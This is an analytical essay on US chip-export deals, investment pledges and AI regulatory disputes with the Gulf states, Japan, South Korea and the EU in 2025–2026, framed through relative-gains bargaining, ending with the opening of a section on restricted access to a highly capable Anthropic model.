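Engineers usually measure an AI data center by the electricity it can draw. A gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can run roughly 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which each use about 2 kilowatts with cooling. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) described plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest of its kind outside the United States. The Emirati AI company G42 is building the first gigawatt, a cluster called Stargate UAE, which the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42.

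Under preliminary terms that Reuters reported, the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies' data centers in the country. In return, the White House said, the Emirates would build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as their own. They also promised to bring their technology controls closer to American ones. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that they promised to cut AI ties with China as well. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

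The matching promise keeps the Emirates from gaining more computing power from the agreement than the United States does, so it is the closest thing to a relative-gains clause in any of these deals. Unlike cutting ties with China and tightening controls, it does not reduce the risk of leakage. But an administration that only wanted investment might have asked for the same promise, and negotiators can easily agree on equal amounts.

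Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, the day before Trump arrived. Nvidia agreed to sell it 18,000 GB300 chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years. Humain is developing its own data centers, some for American customers, including a 500-megawatt one with Elon Musk's xAI. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said the company will not buy from Huawei.

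### How many chips the Gulf could buy

Washington was slow to issue licenses. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2025 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was holding up Nvidia's sales until the Emirates settled the details of their American investments. Washington issued the first licenses under the agreement that month, for American companies' sites in the Emirates but not for G42. Some officials worried about G42's past links with China. But the Emirates had already accepted the security terms, so holding out for investment looks more like a demand for payment than fear of leakage.

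The Commerce Department did not authorize the chips for G42 and Humain until November 19, 2025, when it approved up to 35,000 GB300s for each, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. Earlier that day Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the authorization covered about 6% of that number. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans to install about 27,000 GPUs, starting before the end of the year, with larger installations from mid-2027.

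The Emirates received much better terms in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets the Emirati government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive AI chips without a license or a numerical limit. It gives the same right to Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI for their operations in the country. Everyone else there, including other Emirati state-owned companies, still needs a license or a separate approval.

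The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, while the American companies' approval has no end date. According to the rule's preamble, the two Emirati companies are expected to have become American by then. If they haven't, they will have to apply again. An American G42 would be easier for Washington to inspect and punish. It would also be harder to tell which country gains, because chips in Abu Dhabi run by Sheikh Tahnoun's company would belong, on paper, to an American company.

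The July rule moved the Emirates into a group of countries that consists mainly of NATO members and other allies and does not include Israel or Saudi Arabia. Membership had helped Japan and the Netherlands win their exemptions from the rule on chipmaking tools. Freifeld (2026) points out in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirates are the only member outside the multilateral export control groups.

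For the Emirates, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the country's own export controls, its help against Iran and its investment in the United States, which the bureau valued at over $1 trillion. US statistics have recorded only tens of billions of dollars of Emirati direct investment, so the bureau's figure probably includes pledges and shareholdings.

License-free access removed the occasion for officials to argue over each sale, as a former Commerce Department official told Freifeld, but the argument continued in Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that technology could leak to China. She also said that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. If such a purchase explains the policy, part of the payment for access would have gone to the president's family instead of the United States.

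### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. The site is near an air base that American troops use.

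Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the Emirates were revising the campus, according to The Straits Times. The Emirates were likely to spread most of it across the country instead of using one 10-square-mile site, and to put some of it underground and add air defenses. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Nvidia said in October that its own plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

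By December 8, builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, according to Nagraj (2026) in *UAE–US AI Campus*. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the buildings were entering commissioning, the testing before normal use.

The war made the Emirates' gains riskier but also improved their terms. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the July rule as a reward, and the rule mentions the war before it mentions investment. The rule also says that easier access to military and other sensitive goods will "better equip the UAE defense establishment to support U.S. interests" in the region. Gowa and Mansfield reason about allies in the same way, and a government that follows their reasoning would not need compensation for the Emirates' gain, at least from those goods.

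### Dividing the gains from Stargate UAE

The preliminary terms and the matching promise imply a division of the computing power. Suppose the Emirates import the full 500,000 chips in a year and finance equally powerful data centers in the United States, and American companies run all of the data centers in the United States.

| Chips | Emirates | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Located in the country | 500,000 | About 500,000 |
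| Run by the country's companies | 100,000 | About 900,000 |

The two countries gain the same number of chips when chips are counted by location, so Washington would have nothing to object to at any value of k. The United States gains nine times as many as the Emirates when they are counted by operator. In percentage terms, though, the Emirates gain far more, because they started with little AI computing power. Some of the American data centers might also have found other investors, in which case the matching promise adds fewer than 500,000 chips to what the United States would have had without it.

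Most of the revenue goes to American companies, at least at first. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia received about $35 billion. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts would bring Nvidia $7 billion. With a gross margin above 70%, it would make about $5 billion in gross profit. TSMC and SK Hynix would also earn money from these chips, without having promised any investment.

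The Straits Times puts the cost of the whole gigawatt at $30 billion. That is less than Huang's figure for Nvidia's part alone, so the estimate may leave out equipment that the operators buy. If G42 spent a fifth of the $30 billion on the first phase and earned 10% a year on it, it would receive $600 million a year and need more than eight years to match Nvidia's initial gross profit. By then Nvidia would probably have sold a replacement set of chips.

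Neither country will get many permanent jobs, because a large data center employs thousands of people during construction but only a few hundred afterward. The Emirates' main benefit is the use of the machines. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. A major drawback for the Emirates is the electricity required, since the full campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of current national demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

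Both governments could shut the cluster down. The Emirates control its land and electricity. The United States can let G42's approval lapse in April 2027, which would stop new chips but leave the installed ones working. It could also order the American operators to stop serving particular customers. OpenAI and Oracle would lose one site among many in an Emirati shutdown, while the Emirates would lose most of their advanced computing power in an American one.

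By most of these measures, the United States gains more from the deal than the Emirates. The promised investment therefore looks more like the price a seller with few competitors can charge than like compensation to the United States for falling behind.

### What Japan, South Korea and Europe paid for

Japan and South Korea did not need US licenses for AI chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the South Korean government and four Korean companies, over seven times the number the United States authorized for Humain a few weeks later. The two allies received tariff relief in return for their investment pledges.

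Trump had threatened a 25% tariff on Japanese goods. Under an agreement of July 2025, Japan accepted a 15% tariff on most goods, including cars, and promised to invest $550 billion in the United States by January 2029. Eligible industries include semiconductors and AI. The US president chooses the projects after an American committee has consulted Japan. Japan may decline to pay for a project, but the United States may then raise its tariffs. The two governments split a project's cash flow equally until Japan has recovered its money with interest. After that, the United States takes 90%.

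Suppose Japan invests $10 billion in a plant that yields $1 billion a year for 30 years, ignoring interest. Japan receives $500 million a year for the first 20 years, which returns its $10 billion, and then $100 million a year for the last ten, so it ends up $1 billion ahead. The United States receives the remaining $19 billion, although it also has to supply things such as land and permits. Japan's utility is therefore 1 − 18k, which is negative when k exceeds about 0.06.

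Japan accepted such terms because refusing meant higher tariffs on its car industry, which illustrates Lieshout's point about the consequences of refusal. Without that threat, even a very mild concern for relative gains would have made Japan reject them. Japanese negotiators also stressed that most of the $550 billion would be loans and guarantees from public banks rather than equity.

The first three projects, announced in February 2026, came to about $36 billion. Of that, $33 billion was for a gas-fired power plant in Ohio, intended partly to supply AI data centers. Japan's money is therefore helping to relieve an electricity shortage that could have slowed the growth of American computing power, but Japan gets no computing power in return.

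South Korea promised $350 billion, of which $150 billion is for shipbuilding. The other $200 billion follows the same profit split as Japan's, but Seoul negotiated a limit of $20 billion a year on this investment to protect its currency. South Korea can also ask to change the split if it seems unlikely to recover its money within 20 years, the time recovery takes in the example above.

The European Union got the same 15% tariff ceiling but conceded less. Its joint statement with the United States in August 2025 said that European companies were expected to invest $600 billion by 2028, though the EU cannot compel them to. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, which European data centers wanted anyway, and would adopt security requirements in line with American ones.

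| | Pledge | Share of one year's GDP | What it mainly bought | Who keeps the investment profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates | $1.4 trillion over ten years | About 260% | Chips and closer technology ties | Mostly the Emirati investors |
| Saudi Arabia | $600 billion, later raised | About half | Chips, arms and closer ties | Mostly the Saudi investors |
| Japan | $550 billion | About 14% | Lower tariffs | Half to Japan, later a tenth |
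| South Korea | $350 billion | About 19% | Lower tariffs | Half to South Korea, later a tenth, on the $200 billion |
| European Union | $600 billion, from companies | About 3% | Lower tariffs | The companies |

These totals mix new money with investments that would have happened anyway, so the last column is more informative than the first. Gulf funds own the shares they buy in American data centers, while Japan and South Korea, although treaty allies, agreed to give up most of the later profits on their investments.

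### A tariff on chips that pass through the United States

The 25% tariff of January 2026 barely affects allies. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that it covers chips in two narrow performance ranges, which include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It exempts chips for large American data centers and for several other domestic uses, including research and startups.

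H200s for China have to come to the United States for testing before going to the buyer, so the importer owes the tariff on entry. This gets around the US Constitution's ban on taxing exports. A German company would also pay the tariff if its H200s came through the United States. It would pay nothing if they came directly from a factory in Taiwan, or if it bought the newer GB300, which is too powerful to fall in either range.

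The threat of broad semiconductor tariffs mattered more to allies. The administration said in January that it might impose them later, with relief for companies that build factories in the United States. South Korea had prepared for this in its November 2025 agreement, in which the United States said it intends to give Korean chips terms no less favorable than those in any later deal covering at least as much chip trade, which in practice meant Taiwan's.

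### The draft rule that would have charged allies

On February 26, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a draft rule on AI chip exports to other agencies for review. It would have required US permission for nearly all exports of AI processors, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on a document that tied the conditions to the size of the purchase.

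| Number of chips | Condition in the draft |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | A possible license, with an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that kept them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centers, or security guarantees |

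One of the EU's planned gigafactories, with about 100,000 chips, would have needed government assurances but not an American investment. South Korea's 260,000 GPUs would have exceeded the highest threshold if officials counted by country, but not if they counted by buyer, since no buyer was to get more than about 60,000. A gigawatt site like Stargate UAE would have exceeded it under either method.

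Unlike Biden's three-tier rule, the draft had no list of favored places, so a treaty with the United States would not have exempted anyone. The Commerce Department insisted that its plan would be nothing like Biden's and said it wanted to formalize the approach of its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States.

Saif Khan, a former national security official under Biden, thought the rule could help stop chips from reaching China and make the largest clusters more secure. But he told Reuters that its global license requirements were too broad and raised concern that the administration wanted "negotiation leverage with allies." Monitoring, assurances and inspections all address leakage, as he acknowledged, but investment does not. If the draft did let a buyer's government choose investment instead of security guarantees, fear of leakage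 would not explain why the administration offered that option.

Washington withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason. According to *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026), a former official thought the administration was divided over how to keep America's lead in AI while protecting its security. People who knew the draft told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome, and the department had made the same complaint about Biden's rule.

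No single rule has taken its place. The bureau said in July that it was enforcing the worldwide license requirement only for countries on its lists of concern, excluding allies, and for companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under arms embargoes. The November 19 rule wrote most of this policy into law and extended it, but does not require anyone to invest in the United States.

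That rule does affect allies, because its limits on serving Chinese companies also apply to data centers in countries such as Japan. Morrison Foerster notes that centers already above the limit must get a license within 90 days, or by mid-February 2027, to continue without risking future export restrictions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security is part of the Commerce Department, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The Commerce Department had been the main advocate of trading chips for investment, so its smaller role may help explain why the new rule covers leakage but not payment.

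### The American AI Exports Program

Three days after the draft was withdrawn, the U.S. Department of Commerce invited companies to propose AI packages for sale abroad under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump had ordered in July 2025 (*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). Through the program, American officials help to sell chips, which the draft would have made harder to buy.

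Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a group of companies can propose a complete package of hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. If the Commerce Department accepts the package, officials may promote it to foreign buyers, give its license applications priority and refer it to federal lenders, but they don't promise a license or a loan.

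The rules decide who can share in the gains:

- An American company must lead the group.
- At least 51% of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing in the United States, though the department can make exceptions.
- American owners must hold at least 51% of the company that owns the AI model. An open-weight model from a friendly country also qualifies if an American-owned company installs and supports it.
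- Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot take part.
- A foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its own country.

Under the last of these rules, the French company Mistral could supply a closed model for a package sold in France but not for one sold in Poland. Its open-weight models could go to Poland, but an American company would have to do the paid work of running them. A government might write such a rule to keep allied companies from becoming competitors in other markets, but any export promotion agency might also write it, because its job is to sell its own country's products. Mistral can still sell in Poland without American help, which suggests that the rule is meant more to support American industry than to hold an ally back.

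The 51% hardware requirement may be harder on American companies than on foreign ones because it is based on where hardware is made. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips and use mainly Korean memory.

The Commerce Department received 78 applications to its AI export program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that the department chose 33 groups in November and was by then calling the program "American SI Exports," with "SI" standing for "super intelligence." Applications for specific foreign deals were to open on November 30, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

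In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worry that the program will approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, it changes little about how the United States and its allies divide the gains. The program could matter more where a Chinese offer is cheaper and federal loans would let an American group match it.

### Payments and new comparisons

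A side payment settles a relative-gains dispute only if it narrows the gap in gains. Japan's payment widened the gap by adding most of the profits on $550 billion of projects to what American companies already earned in Japan. The Emirates' matching promise evened out the location of chips but widened the gap on other measures. Washington relaxed its chip restrictions after the Emirates promised investment and helped in a war, and it eased tariffs on Japan and Korea after each agreed to pay. All this fits ordinary bargaining in which the United States had more leverage.

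Payments can also create a dispute between two buyers who had none before. In the earlier example of a chip deal, the United States gives an ally 3 of its 16 units, and both end with 13. Suppose that ally is Japan, and South Korea has the same deal without the discount. If South Korea compares itself with Japan and its k is 1, its utility falls from 10 to 7 when Japan gets the discount, although its own deal has not changed. Washington can restore South Korea's utility by giving it the same 3 units, but then every other buyer will want them too. Comparisons between buyers can also help the seller. Once the Emirates had paid for chips, American officials could ask why Japan should get them for nothing, and the February draft included roughly that question.

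Partners without treaties did not get better access to chips than allies, because the draft never took effect. Even after July, the Emirates needed a list of approved buyers, which Japan did not need, and Saudi Arabia still needed licenses. Partners without treaties did get better investment terms, but the public complaints in Tokyo and Seoul were mostly about the size of their own pledges and the danger to South Korea's currency. Neither government emphasized the profits that Gulf funds could keep.

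South Korea compared its trade terms with those of Japan and Taiwan. From September 2025 the United States charged a 15% tariff on Japanese cars but still charged 25% on Korean cars, and Korean officials and carmakers pressed for equal treatment until they got it in November. In January 2026 Taiwan won tariff relief for chipmakers that build American factories, letting them import up to two and a half times their planned US output duty-free during construction. Seoul immediately said it would seek terms at least as good, citing a clause in its own agreement.

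Even a Korean government that did not mind Taiwan's prosperity (k at zero) would demand the same terms as Taiwan, because Samsung will lose American orders if TSMC can import chips duty-free and Samsung cannot. Seoul asked for a lower tariff on South Korea, although a higher one on Taiwan would have closed the gap just as well and helped Samsung more.

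## Whose rules apply to AI: regulatory disputes among allies, 2025 and 2026

The tariff agreements of 2025 also covered regulation. The United States wanted the European Union and South Korea to promise that their rules for digital companies would not hurt American ones. Many of those American companies also build AI, and a government without a frontier developer can influence foreign developers mainly by setting conditions for selling in its market.

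### How a rule moves gains

Much of the cost of complying with AI rules is fixed. If a company must spend €10 million to test and document a model, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns €100 billion a year and 10% for one that earns €100 million. A European rule can therefore hurt a European start-up more than it hurts Google, even if Google objects more strongly.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and restrict their sale in the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

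A company also gains if other countries copy the rules it already follows at home. Lawyers call the spread of European rules the Brussels effect. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement over whether AI rules will spread the same way. One view is that they won't, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the extra paperwork only in Europe. The other is that they will, because the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code of practice apply to the model itself, so a developer that signs the code will probably follow it worldwide.

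### A payoff table for two standards

In this invented example, the United States and the EU each choose between American-style and European-style rules. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the European payoff second.

| | EU uses American-style rules | EU uses European-style rules |
|---|---|---|
| US uses American-style rules | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| US uses European-style rules | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

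If both sides keep their own rules, companies have to comply with two sets and each side gets a payoff of 2. Either common standard would give both sides more, but each gets 5 only if the other adopts its standard. Krasner described this kind of dispute in telecommunications, and it can arise even if neither side cares about relative gains.

But such a concern can make the quarrel impossible to settle. If the EU has a k of 1, a common American-style standard is worth 3 − (5 − 3) = 1 to it, so it prefers separate rules, which are worth 2. The same holds for any k above 0.5.

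The EU might also refuse because its voters want more protection than American-style rules provide. If that lowered its payoff from the American standard from 3 to 1, it would refuse even if k were zero. And if companies could comply with both sets of rules at almost no extra cost, separate rules might be worth 2.9 to each side, and neither would have much reason to give way. Differences between US and EU rules are therefore weak evidence of relative-gains thinking.

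### The rules in December 2026

| | Binding duties on developers of the strongest models | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Testing and incident reporting, normally for models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | Risk management above 10^26 operations, if the model meets two other conditions | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |
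| Japan | A general duty to cooperate with government policy | None, though ministries can investigate and give guidance |
| Britain | None | Only under laws for particular sectors, such as online safety |
| United States | No general federal duties, though California has its own law | Depends on the state |

Differences in penalties help explain why American companies complain mostly about Europe. A developer with a turnover of €100 billion risks a fine of €3 billion under the EU's AI Act and about $20,000 under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Korean act also requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative, which domestic companies do not need.

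The two laws also set different thresholds for treating a model as dangerous. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally count as a systemic risk in the EU but fall below South Korea's threshold, which is the same as California's.

The EU has already softened its AI Act. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027 to comply. High-risk systems built into products have until August 2, 2028. The amendment also added bans, including one on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment gave the Commission's AI Office a larger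 role in enforcement.

Brussels did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on August 24. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. But the Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) points out that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers say about themselves.

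Japan's law of May 2025 looks much weaker, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey." Japan also requires companies to test the generative AI they sell to the government. Britain's AI Security Institute examines only the frontier models that developers choose to submit.

A US executive order of June 2, 2026 addressed the security risks of the strongest AI models but imposed no mandatory rules on their developers, according to Scott's *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (2026).

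### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues reviewed the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. They found 382 provisions on general-purpose AI that covered risk assessment, testing, prohibitions or the reporting of serious incidents. Of these, 85 were binding and in force. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, together more than half. Several American allies and partners had written many provisions but made few of them binding.

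| | Provisions found | Binding and in force |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 44 | 12 |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 |
| Japan | 25 | 0 |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 |
| France and Germany, national rules only | 15 | 0 |
| Israel | 8 | 0 |

Britain's twelve duties come from two laws, on online safety and on crime, and none applies to a company because it develops a general-purpose model. Only the EU and South Korea base any duty on a property of the model itself, such as the computing power used to train it. Elsewhere, duties usually depend on who uses a system and for what.

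The study's categories came partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. The study also left out defense and recorded what the rules require, not whether anyone enforces them. Still, the differences are too large for these governments to look like a bloc. If they had wanted above all to limit the American lead, they could have combined their markets behind one set of demands. The study found no shared threshold or definition that would let them do so.

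The EU has also had little success exporting its standard. Swiss experts told the researchers that their country relies on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU instead of writing a similar law. Chile's government drafted a bill modeled closely on the act, but industry, academics and civil society groups opposed it, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not advanced it.

### The Paris declaration

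In February 2025 France hosted an AI summit and asked governments to sign a declaration in favor of open, inclusive, safe and sustainable AI. About sixty did, including Japan, South Korea, Canada and China. The United States and Britain refused.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The British government, by contrast, said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

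The declaration was not binding, so signing it would not have directly burdened any American company. Washington was probably more concerned about what such texts might lead to. By not signing, it stayed free to act and gave up nothing, while the governments that signed got no commitment from the country with the most frontier developers.

The Commission withdrew a draft law on liability for harm caused by AI that same week, although its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, denied that it was yielding to American pressure. Britain gained little lasting favor with Washington, which suspended a technology agreement between the two countries in December 2025, reportedly over issues including Britain's digital services tax and food standards.

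### Trade threats over digital rules

The sharpest transatlantic disputes have been over two other European laws. The Digital Markets Act stops the largest platforms from favoring their own services, and the Digital Services Act deals with harmful and illegal content. Washington has also objected to taxes on the revenue of digital companies.

Canada was the first ally to give in. President Trump broke off trade talks in June 2025 over Canada's digital services tax, and Ottawa dropped the tax two days later, the day before the first payments were due. The talks resumed, and American companies saved an estimated $2 billion.

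The EU conceded much less. In its August 2025 joint statement with the United States, it confirmed that it would not make large websites pay network operators for carrying their traffic, and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers." They soon disagreed about what that meant. Brussels insisted that its digital laws were not part of the deal. But Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025) reports that in December the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the agreement contained language on fair treatment for American digital companies. The EU had just fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million. That month Greer's office named European companies that it might restrict in response, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral.

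On July 23, 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act: €460 million for favoring its own services in search results, and €430 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers outside its app store (European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The next day Trump said his administration was starting an investigation of the EU under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that burden American commerce (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

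In November Greer's office proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods under the same section, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). The proposal is based on findings of excess manufacturing capacity, which USTR (2026) announced for 14 economies, so it does not appear to be the punishment Trump had threatened.

By early December, American threats had not made the EU repeal either digital law. They may have contributed to the AI Act's delay, but so did pressure from European companies. In July 2025 dozens of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The EU also did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which affect American developers most. It would have done so if it had mainly wanted to please the United States.

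### South Korea's platform bills

South Korean lawmakers had proposed limits on how the largest online platforms treat merchants and competitors. The bills would have covered Google and Apple as well as the Korean companies Naver and Kakao. Members of the US Congress objected that the bills would single out American companies and help Chinese ones, and the administration took up the complaint in its tariff talks.

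In a November 2025 joint statement, South Korea promised that its digital laws, including any platform rules, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. By then its governing party had postponed the rules for dominant platforms. South Korea got its lower car tariff, though its $350 billion investment pledge was a much larger concession. The delay benefited Google and Apple and left Korean merchants without some of the protection they had hoped for.

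Naver and Kakao also gained, and Naver is one of South Korea's main AI developers. Washington asked only for equal treatment and accepted a delay that helped both Naver and Google. If it had been trying to hold back Korean technology, it would have wanted a strict law for Naver with an exemption for Google.

### The G7 summit

A day after the US order of June 2, 2026, the European Commission published proposals to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology. Canada followed on June 4 with a strategy that promised public investment and closer ties with other countries. Scott reported that Washington opposed any multilateral agreement that might weaken its industrial advantage.

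Newsday (2026) reported that when the leaders met in Évian, France, in mid-June, President Macron asked the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together. A few days earlier, the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Macron welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist." Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, described the consensus on governance as "we need something." The meeting produced no common rules, so the United States and the other countries remained free to act alone.

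Washington's wish to protect an industrial advantage sounds like relative-gains thinking, but it could equally be a wish to spare American companies the cost of new rules. But at the same meeting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an international forum to set standards for testing, so at least one of the companies Washington was protecting apparently did not expect common standards to hurt it. A large developer might even welcome them, since smaller competitors would find the fixed costs harder to bear.

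The EU has kept seeking international agreement on AI. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the EU had backed a proposal led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, which twenty other countries had signed. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity for talks with American lawmakers on global rules.

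### Do US officials mind Europe's gains?

In his statement on the Google fine, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (USTR, 2026), Greer complains of risks to users' privacy and security, "forced technology transfer" and unreasonable penalties. These are mainly harms to an American company and its customers.

However, Greer also pointed out that the EU's fines on Google exceeded 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute, according to 冯 (2026), *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*. This is a complaint about what Europe gains, but a fine only transfers money, so Europe's gain equals the American loss and objecting to the gain also means objecting to the loss. The sum is also small for Google, since the July fine is about a day's revenue for its parent company.

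The complaint about technology transfer refers to two other actions under the Digital Markets Act. One is about letting rival AI assistants use the same features of Google's Android phone software as its own Gemini, and the other is about sharing search data with competitors. The rivals that would benefit include OpenAI and other American companies, so the administration was defending one American company against a rule that would help others. That looks more like the influence of a powerful domestic firm than concern about Europe catching up, although the complaint could reflect the same fear of creating a competitor that led Washington to withhold source code from Japan in 1989.

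In his Paris speech, Vance urged Europeans to loosen their rules partly for the sake of their own AI industry. This also suggests that he did not fear that industry's success, since an official who did would have asked Europe to exempt only American companies.

### Is European regulation a bid for advantage?

*The EU’s Latest Google Fine* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, calls the Digital Markets Act an "extractive mechanism." It counts three major penalties against Google in under a year, totaling about €7.9 billion. Five of the seven companies the act covers are American. Fortune (2026) quotes Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, defending the July fine as a matter of consumers' rights: "The best products should succeed because they’re better."

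The act applies to very large platforms, and Europe has hardly any, so even a law written only to protect consumers from such platforms would fall mostly on Americans. The list of companies therefore doesn't settle whether the act was aimed at Americans. But European governments knew they were regulating mostly American companies, and the burden on their own was light.

The European Commission says in *AI Act* that the law addresses the risks of AI and "positions Europe to play a leading role globally," so the EU wanted influence as well as safety. The 2026 delay of some of the law's rules could look like favoritism, since it gave many European manufacturers and banks more time while the rules for mostly American models went ahead.

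Yet the governments with AI companies to promote were the ones that resisted those rules. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for general-purpose models with self-regulation, partly for the sake of Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations did not favor Mistral either, since Epoch AI estimates that the company had already passed it in 2024. Schwab and colleagues place all of Mistral's models below 10^26 operations, so a threshold at that level, like South Korea's, would have spared Europe's leading developer and still covered the largest American models.

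## Who may use the strongest models: the access disputes of 2026

The EU can restrict the sale of an AI model in its market, but it cannot make a foreign company sell one there. That mattered little until April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous for general sale. European institutions asked for access. In June the US government cut off all foreign users' access to the model's successor for 18 days, and allied leaders began asking to be treated as "trusted partners."

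### Mythos Preview and its first users

Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than most human specialists. According to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the model apparently found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals and hostile intelligence services would have wanted the same ability. Anthropic therefore gave the model to only about 50 organizations at first, in a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

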